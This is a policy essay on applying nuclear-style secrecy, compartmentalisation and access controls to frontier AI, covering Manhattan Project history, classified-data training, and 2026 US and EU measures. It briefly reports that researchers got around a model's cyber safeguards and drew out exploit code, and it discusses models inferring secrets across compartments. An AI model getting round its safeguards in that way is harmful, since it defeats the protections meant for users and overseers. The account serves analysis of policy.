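Mark and Scher examine how Congress might extend the nuclear model to AI research, and call the policy sound, though they do not rank it above others. They argue that some results, whether training methods or finished weights, would let hostile states or terrorists do great harm, and they compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. But AI's many civilian uses weaken the comparison. A better training method also improves models that teach children algebra, so a law that restricted the method to prevent dangerous uses would block ordinary ones too.

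The argument also holds only if secrecy denies rivals something they could not soon find for themselves. The best historical example in its favour comes from 1940, when American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it. Secrecy helped in that case, but it protected only one number and relied on a rival's mistake. In a counterexample from cryptography, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the essentials of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997. American academics had discovered and published the same ideas by 1977.

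The proposal would fill a gap in existing law, since the executive order cannot cover a company's own research. Supporters add that secrecy must begin at creation, because a researcher can post a result in an afternoon and an agency may take a month to read it. But if secrecy is automatic, researchers have to recognise a secret without being told. "Design of atomic weapons" is a fairly clear category and has been stable for decades. An AI statute would have to distinguish dangerous research from ordinary research, and that distinction would change as the field did. Mark and Scher calculate that under normal procedures a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 or more in public comment and up to 90 in a final review. They would have Congress exempt the agency from much of this process, which would make the rules faster to change but harder for researchers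 to keep up with.

Finally, the benefit of classification has to exceed the loss to science and commerce, which is separate from the harm secrecy does inside a programme. A company whose main product became Restricted Data could lawfully sell it only to the government. The 1954 reforms suggest that Congress would come under pressure to loosen such a law once an industry depended on the secrets, and the AI industry would already exist when the law was passed.

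Free speech is the main legal objection. Classifying a paper does not by itself stop anyone from printing it, so the government would have to ask a court for an order, as it did in 1971 and 1979. Courts call such an order a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The usual test, from the Pentagon Papers case, is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 the government could cite bombs that had already exploded. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubted that speculative risks, even existential ones, would meet the test. The government's secret testing of cyber capabilities may since have given it firmer evidence, but it would have to show that evidence to a judge.

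One reply is that weights are not speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They cite the Bernstein appeal as having denied protection to object code, the form of a program that machines run, but the opinion expressly left object code undecided, and the court later withdrew it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Licensing is also the better reply to the objection as a whole. If officials had to judge each release by published standards, decide promptly and defend any refusal in court, judges would treat the scheme more leniently than a ban on publication. But this would be a permit system rather than classification,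 and a company refused a permit could still use its model and talk about it.

The practical objection to classification is that knowledge spreads anyway. Toby Ord, in a study reviewed by Hatz, points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under security as strict as Los Alamos's, with rival teams close behind. An American statute also would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that made the same discovery and published it. Supporters can answer that delay is useful, and that no terrorist group is known to have obtained a bomb during decades of nuclear secrecy. But such a group would also have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which states guarded, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed.

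Weights are easier to keep secret than ideas. An engineer who changes jobs can remember a training method but not a file of billions of numbers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open models can work only at the right chokepoints. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a secrecy law would have to apply before release. Companies that sell access to their models already have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret. The law would add criminal penalties for leaks and prevent the companies from later choosing to publish.

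## Need-to-know: dividing knowledge inside a secret programme

Classification keeps a secret from outsiders, but it doesn't protect against cleared people, who may talk carelessly or turn out to be spies. Compartments reduce this risk by splitting a programme into parts, each with its own list of people allowed access. A spy can then betray only what is in their own compartment, and if something leaks, investigators start with a short list of suspects.

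### Groves's rule

General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Workers were to know only what their jobs required. He believed the rule also made them more productive, because it kept them from being distracted by one another's problems. The main sites were far apart. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Scientists at one site needed permission to discuss their work with scientists at another.

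About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. In August 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen of them understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand more knew it had to do with atoms. Those figures were a journalist's guess, but they fit what is known of Oak Ridge. At the Y-12 plant there, young women, many just out of high school, adjusted knobs to keep needles in position on their dials, without knowing that the machines were separating uranium. Kenneth Nichols, who later argued for military custody of the bomb, recalled a contest in which the women produced more than a team of physicists, who kept stopping to investigate every flicker. Not knowing the purpose of routine work like this did no harm to output and may have helped it.

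The rule applied to senior people too. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about the plant in Washington State but dropped the matter at the request of the war secretary, Henry Stimson. When he became president on 12 April 1945, he had heard rumours of a secret weapon but knew no details. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him that evening, and Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April, about fifteen weeks before Hiroshima. By then Soviet intelligence had a description of the plutonium bomb.

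One of its sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and joined the British bomb project in 1941. He came to New York with a British team at the end of 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion, one of the methods of enriching uranium. Compartments limited what he learned there. His courier, Harry Gold, later testified that Fuchs knew only that the diffusion plant was somewhere in the South. In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let senior scientists discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting. Fuchs worked on implosion, which meant squeezing a plutonium core with explosives, and in 1945 he gave Gold a detailed account of it.

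Need-to-know could not have stopped Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union, because he needed the information for his work as a theorist at Los Alamos. Vetting could have stopped him, but the British security service cleared him despite reports of his communism, and Groves accepted its assurance. Compartments did restrict what David Greenglass, a machinist in the Los Alamos workshops who also spied for the Soviet Union, could learn. Physicists who examined his sketch of the bomb in the 1960s judged it crude.

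### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The best-known story of the rule's dangers comes from *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture by Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young theorist. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge to check the plant's measurements and saw men wheeling around a tank of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had enriched it, and they saw no reason not to.

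The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and that they would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but under the worst conditions less than one kilogram dissolved in water is enough. The people handling the solution did not even know it was for a bomb.

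Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. He found barrels stored against both sides of the same wall, so two stocks that were safe separately might not be safe together. Oppenheimer had told him that if the army would not let him explain the physics, he should say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how it worked. The senior officer thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then lectured the staff on neutrons, and the engineers redesigned their storage.

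Feynman told the story thirty years later and enjoyed storytelling, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But wartime papers support the core of his account. The historian Peter Galison used them in *Feynman's War* (1998) to reconstruct the safety recommendations that Feynman drew up for uranium of different enrichments. Los Alamos's official history, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), records no accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge during the war, but records one at the Y-12 plant there in June 1958. Enriched uranium solution ran into a drum that workers thought was collecting water. The burst of radiation exposed eight of them, but the accident did not wreck the building. Feynman's talk of the plant exploding therefore exaggerates the likely result, though such an accident could have killed men standing near the tank.

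The staff could not have found this mistake by working more carefully, because the rules withheld a fact they needed and they had no way of knowing they lacked it.

### Venona

Compartments can also keep a secret from the people who would act on it. In February 1943 American army codebreakers began work on cables that Soviet officials in the United States had sent home. The Soviets used one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if each sheet is used only once, but in 1942 their printers had produced duplicate sheets. Over many years the codebreakers used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages, in a project later called Venona. In 1949 the messages led the FBI to Fuchs, who had gone back to Britain. Neither government wanted to reveal the codebreaking in court, so the case against him depended on a confession, which a British interrogator obtained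 in January 1950.

The army told the FBI and the British about Venona but did not formally bring in the CIA until 1952. The Soviet Union learned of it before then. William Weisband, a Russian linguist working beside the codebreakers, had probably warned Moscow by 1948. Kim Philby, the British intelligence liaison in Washington and a Soviet agent, officially received the results from 1949.

Historians disagree about whether anyone told President Truman about Venona. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in *Secrecy* (1998) that nobody did. He relied on an FBI memo of October 1949, according to which General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would decide whether the president needed to know about the messages. Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in *Sacred Secrets* (2002) that Truman did know, relying partly on a former codebreaker's memories. The government's 1996 collection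 of Venona documents reports no definitive evidence that anyone briefed him. It adds that his public dismissals of spy charges suggest he either never heard of Venona or did not grasp its importance.

Moynihan has the better evidence, since he relies on a document from the time and the Schecters rely on recollections from decades later. But the memo shows only who took responsibility for telling the president, and Bradley could have told him in an unrecorded conversation. Truman did receive FBI reports about Soviet agents. If he did not know that some of the claims rested on the Soviets' own cables, he had no good way to tell them from gossip. He also distrusted the FBI's director.

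### Special access programmes

The United States still uses compartments for its most closely guarded secrets. The Defense Department calls many of them special access programmes, and the intelligence agencies run a parallel system called sensitive compartmented information. Under Obama's 2009 order, only a few senior officials may create a special access programme, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for access are not enough. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each programme every year. An official "reads in" each new member, who signs a separate secrecy agreement. The Defense Department acknowledges some programmes and keeps the existence of others secret, so an engineer may not know that people in the next office are working on the same problem.

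### What each exclusion buys

Excluding people from a programme lowers the risk of a leak but raises the risk that an error goes unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the programme's secret and a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that everyone misses the flaw is 0.98ⁿ.

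| People inside | Chance of a leak | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 36% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |

Which programme is better depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much a flaw would do. But real people are not interchangeable, and in the historical cases who was inside mattered more than how many were. Thousands of Oak Ridge operators could have walked past the green liquid without seeing anything wrong, while one physicist saw the problem at once. The most useful people to admit are therefore those who understand several parts of the work, but they are also the most useful to a foreign spy service.

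Safety work needs someone who can cross compartments, and at Oak Ridge one such person was a Soviet agent. The American army drafted George Koval and sent him there in 1944 as a health physics officer. His job was to check radiation levels around the plant, which gave him access to areas closed to most of the staff. Moscow's record of the value of his reports is thin, so it is hard to tell how much he gave away.

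Critics of Groves thought he had struck the balance badly. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped start the American programme, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because scientists in different groups had not combined their results. Szilard had quarrelled with Groves throughout, and there is no way to check his figure. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early nuclear diplomacy Hatz reviews, argue more broadly that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate, and that it undermines the trust that cooperation needs.

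Dividing knowledge can occasionally help to catch errors. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, read the stolen American material and kept its origin from most of his colleagues. When they reached the same result on their own, he had some assurance that the Americans had not planted it. This worked because Kurchatov could compare his colleagues' results with the American material. A few people in Groves's project also saw everything, but none of them was watching the tanks at Oak Ridge.

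### A model that has read two compartments

Need-to-know depends on each secret being held in a document or a person's mind, and on guards being able to check who is allowed access. A model trained on secrets from many compartments does not meet those conditions. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data, which MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March, could produce such a model. An unnamed defence official expected the training to make models more accurate at some tasks. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts had allowed training only for older image-recognition models and on commercially available data.

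Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that an analyst who works on Iraq should not see secret sources' reports on Chinese weapons, but could get them by asking an AI assistant that had learned all the agency's secrets. Raymond now runs a company that sells a remedy, so he has a reason to stress the danger. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy at Google and OpenAI, raises the same concern. According to Mondo's *Pentagon ide korak dalje*, he worries more that one model serving the whole department would reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance than that secrets would leak to the public, since the models would be closed.

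An invented case shows why this is hard to prevent. A model has learned from two compartments, one containing satellite photographs of a foreign missile base and the other containing reports from an agent who works in the base's fuel depot. An officer cleared only for the photographs asks when the missiles will next be ready to fire. The photographs suggest June at the earliest. The agent has reported that fuel will arrive on 14 May.

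If the model answers "mid-May", it reveals no name and quotes no report. But the officer knows what the photographs show, so he can work out that there is a better source. If he repeats the date in a message to an allied headquarters and the message leaks, the enemy can ask who knew about the fuel. If the model refuses to answer, he learns from the refusal that there is something to hide. If it answers "June", it keeps the secret by giving him a date that others in his own government know is wrong.

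Human organisations face the same choice and usually leave it to a supervisor who is cleared for both compartments. She can warn people to prepare for May without saying why, and she can be held accountable if she gets it wrong. A model would make such decisions thousands of times a day, and its weights would not record which compartment an answer came from.

The strictest solution is to treat the model as belonging to both compartments and let only people cleared for both use it. This follows the ordinary rule for a document that mixes secrets. But each compartment added to the training data reduces the number of people who can use the model, and almost nobody would be allowed to use one trained on all of them.

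The department could instead train a separate model for each compartment. The officer's model would not be trained on the agent's reports, so no question could extract them. This protects secrets best, but it loses the connections between compartments that made joint training attractive. An officer cleared for two compartments could consult both models, but neither would connect the photographs with the fuel. Training a model for every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations. The department would also have to test each model, and train it again whenever the developer released a better version.

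Another approach is to train one model on everything and filter what it tells each user. A filter can catch an agent's name, but it will have trouble with "mid-May", an ordinary phrase that is secret only because of where it came from. The filter's designers have to know all the secrets it protects, which creates a new group of people with very broad access. A patient user can also piece together a secret from the answers to many harmless questions. Removing the sensitive details before training is safer, but the model then misses much of what it was supposed to learn.

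The method already in use, retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the secrets out of the model's weights. Documents stay in a searchable library. When the officer asks his question, software searches only the files he may read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer, "June". The model holds no information about the agent. According to German, such systems are often set to delete the exchange when the session ends.

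Retrieval preserves the need-to-know rule, including its drawbacks. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the dilemma a "Catch-22" in the same article, because a model given too much information contains more than it should and one given too little cannot do its job. A model limited to what one Oak Ridge foreman was allowed to read would not have warned him about the water unless its public training data had included enough physics. Today's models are trained on plenty of published physics, so they could probably give that warning, but the missing fact in a modern secret programme is more likely to be secret itself.

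The method also relies on accurate labels. In October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, complained in a memo that outdated procedures produced "incorrect classifications" and trapped "vital data in stovepipes", as ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports. An earlier Air Force notice reported high error rates and frequent overclassification. Software that follows a wrong label will withhold a file from someone who needs it or release it to someone who should not have it, and will do so faster than a clerk would. Feinberg plans to try AI tools for the labelling as well, beginning with a limited pilot within 180 days.

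Even if every file were labelled correctly, a model could still infer sensitive information by combining them. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology supplier, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A logistics officer may properly read maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If he asks a model which units will struggle over the next sixty days, it can combine them into a list of the army's weak points that appears in none of the files. A human analyst could do the same, but it would take her days, and a supervisor would probably see the result before anyone circulated it.

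Security worries tend to overshadow an argument for the broader model. A system that had read every compartment could notice that two groups were about to make a dangerous mistake, as Segrè did by walking through the plant. The department could restrict the system to a few fully cleared reviewers, who would decide what to pass on. This would keep some of the benefit without opening the compartments to every user, but it would also put all the secrets in one file that a single thief could copy.

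### What has become of the plan

No public record shows that training on classified data has begun. The Pentagon declined to comment on the March report, and the official who described the plan said the department would first test the idea on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The department has not published any results. The agreements with eight companies in May concern running AI on classified networks, which does not require training the models on the data they process there.

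The contracts suggest, but do not establish, that companies may train their models on secrets. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI could receive mission briefings and benchmark datasets. The stated aim was the "iterative refinement" of their models for work that included intelligence analysis. A benchmark normally measures a model without changing it, so these terms do not amount to permission to train on secrets. Officials blacked out the descriptions of later deliverables.

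The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a document about OpenAI with a clause on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft. The February 2026 contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but its text is fully redacted. Refining a model could mean training it on secret reports, or only adjusting its behaviour with unclassified examples. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its cleared engineers will work alongside the government, so some company staff will be close to the secrets either way.

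The department's purchasing habits may count against the plan. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. He wants several suppliers because the leading model changes often. The department can use a library of secret documents with whichever model it buys next. If it trained the secrets into one company's weights instead, it would have to repeat the training, and guard another set of weights containing them, each time it switched.

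## Access: who decides which people and countries may use a model

Access is permission to use a model without having custody of it. The decision to grant an officer access is separate from the rules on secrets, which limit what she can learn from the model once she is using it.

Until 2026 developers made nearly all of these decisions themselves. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because its staff thought such technology would soon be useful for propaganda. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, that release set the precedent for today's practice. In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which by its own account had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, let selected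 banks, software firms and communications companies use it to repair their own systems. *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) counts 20 participating organisations at first and 150 later. Anthropic worked with the government during this period, but no law required an official to approve the list of participants.

That changed in June, and within a month the American government had asked to see new models before anyone else, forced one company to take two models off the market, and persuaded another to hold back a third.

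### The order of 2 June and its unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials sixty days to develop a classified set of tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre CAISI had until then led the government's work with developers, helps only as a consultant.

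The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was still building would qualify. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. For example, if a company planned to give a new model to forty banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public in April, officials could start using it as early as 30 January, 30 days before the banks and power companies.

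An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had set the window at 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory. The signed order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that Trump had no choice about this, because a compulsory scheme needs authority from Congress and the order cites none. Like most executive orders, it also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot use the order itself to challenge how officials classify its model or choose its partners.

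On 4 August officials took the companies through the finished draft at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. What is known of its contents comes mostly from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered these details:

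- It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had clearly defined neither condition.
- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Early checkpoints do not count.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs its use in detail, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff.
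- Models with published weights appear to fall outside it.

A New York Times report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, adds that officials told the companies they would check whether a model could help make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so if the report is right, the review had expanded beyond the order's text within two months.

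Leaving out open models makes some sense because officials cannot choose who uses a file that anyone can download, though they could still examine the model before its developer published it. An executive briefed on the policy told the Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. Some makers of open models dislike the exemption because, they told Nolan, customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to the framework among the things outsiders did not know. The administration is not known to have released it since.

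The public also lost a source of test results. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, and according to other reports, officials ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the June order and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He noted that CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American firms avoid insecure products. The centre was still not publishing in November, so the request seems to have had little effect. The White House has given no public reason for the halt. One possible reason is that CAISI's cyber results would now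 overlap with a benchmark that the June order makes secret, but that would not explain why the centre stopped publishing its other findings.

The administration's later measures concern how companies supervise their models more than who may use them. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days from 4 October to recommend how to oversee the technology, and that Clayton has said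 it is considering mandatory incident reports. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian agency. She was rewriting it as Democrats prepared to take over both houses in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic set them to refuse even some cyber work that was probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe.

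Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide by midnight. Its other models stayed on sale.

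The letter, as quoted by RUSI, cited a broad concern with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

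Anthropic says it then ran the same tasks on other models. By its account, several weaker ones, including a Chinese open model, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the directive kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the government has not published an assessment to compare with it.

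| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners, American and foreign |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations that the government had approved |
| 1 July | The public | The same organisations, with others to follow |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, rescinded the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The main addition was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

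Anthropic made several commitments at the same time. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and its engineers will help officials test them. It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and share threat reports before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of earlier cooperation. The government did not publicly explain why it lifted the ban, so outsiders cannot tell which of the commitments, if any, were conditions for lifting it.

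### Whether answering a question is an export

The directive relied on export-control law, which normally governs goods and technical secrets that leave the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The directive could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If an American firm in Ohio shows controlled technology to a German engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as sending the technology to Germany, even if the engineer never leaves Ohio or copies anything. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

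The doctrine covers the "release" of technology or source code, and a chatbot's reply probably releases neither. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

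The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, and the rules still exempt object code from the deemed-export doctrine. According to Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

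The legal case was therefore stronger against Anthropic's foreign engineers than against its customers, because showing the weights to an engineer who works with them is probably a release of the technology. But the order was so disruptive because it affected so many customers.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. One of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence users from a set list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including those with no connection to military intelligence. The department had no existing category for models because the Trump administration had rescinded, in May 2025, a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the control list.

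Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the directive. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the legal theory, so the department could use it again.

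Fable 5 had a physical chokepoint in the company's servers, and one letter closed them in less than seven hours. This answers the objection in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls need a physical chokepoint.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but began with a small group of partners and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news".

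Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which suggests that the company chose them and told officials. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says the government was picking the customers and approving them case by case, which would be much closer to licensing. The request reportedly came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. Unnamed sources also said that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval. Altman told his staff in a memo that this was not the company's "preferred long-term model".

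Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, less than half the 30 that the June order allows. But officials had not finished the framework, and no published order or statute required OpenAI to wait. By December, the only public records of the request were still OpenAI's statements and press reports.

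On paper, OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the company went along because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, and OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. The practice spread to Google, which announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini.

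### Allies inside and outside the door

The United States has denied a close ally access to atomic secrets before. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to continue full atomic collaboration after Japan's defeat. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, few of its members knew about the wartime agreements. The Act cut off the exchange of atomic secrets with all foreign countries, including Britain.

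In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. Britain and the United States agreed on some limited exchanges in 1948, but talks about closer cooperation collapsed after Fuchs's arrest in 1950. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the president could share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, because it had spent a decade developing weapons whose designs the United States would not share.

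The exclusion of June 2026 was much shorter than the one under the 1946 Act. British scientists could partly reconstruct from memory the knowledge that the Act denied them, but the Commerce Department's letter denied foreigners the use of Fable 5 itself, and knowing how to use the model didn't help once it was off. Neither measure distinguished allies from enemies, though officials could have added a one-sentence exception for allies to the letter.

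Official ties seem to have survived better than commercial ones. Nolan reports that in July Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important cyber safeguards switched off, which is deeper access than any paying customer had. A British hospital or bank had learned that it could lose a model overnight and that nobody would explain why. Official access may not be secure either, since one of Conner's open questions is whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

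RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen the case for national AI programmes. British defence companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to build up European computing. These plans have other causes too, and RUSI doubts that they will bring real independence. Countries with less money may turn to Chinese open models, because they can keep their own copies. At the G7 summit in France that month, Trump and European leaders met the heads of the AI companies but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the directive.

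### Published powers in Europe

The European Union also claims the right to examine frontier models before or after release, but it has written its powers into law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for that purpose. The request must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer under Article 93 to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

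The EU's threshold is also public. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can work out whether its model exceeds the threshold, argue that the model should not count, and challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Training computation is a crude measure of risk, since a smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one harmless. The American benchmark tests the capability that worries officials, but developers have to ask the NSA for the threshold.

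These powers have limits. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to an office that can also punish them, and that the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" that developers should give outside testers. The office can only inspect a model or remove it from sale. If the US government tells an American company to stop serving Europeans, the Act does not oblige the company to continue.

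### Should officials decide case by case?

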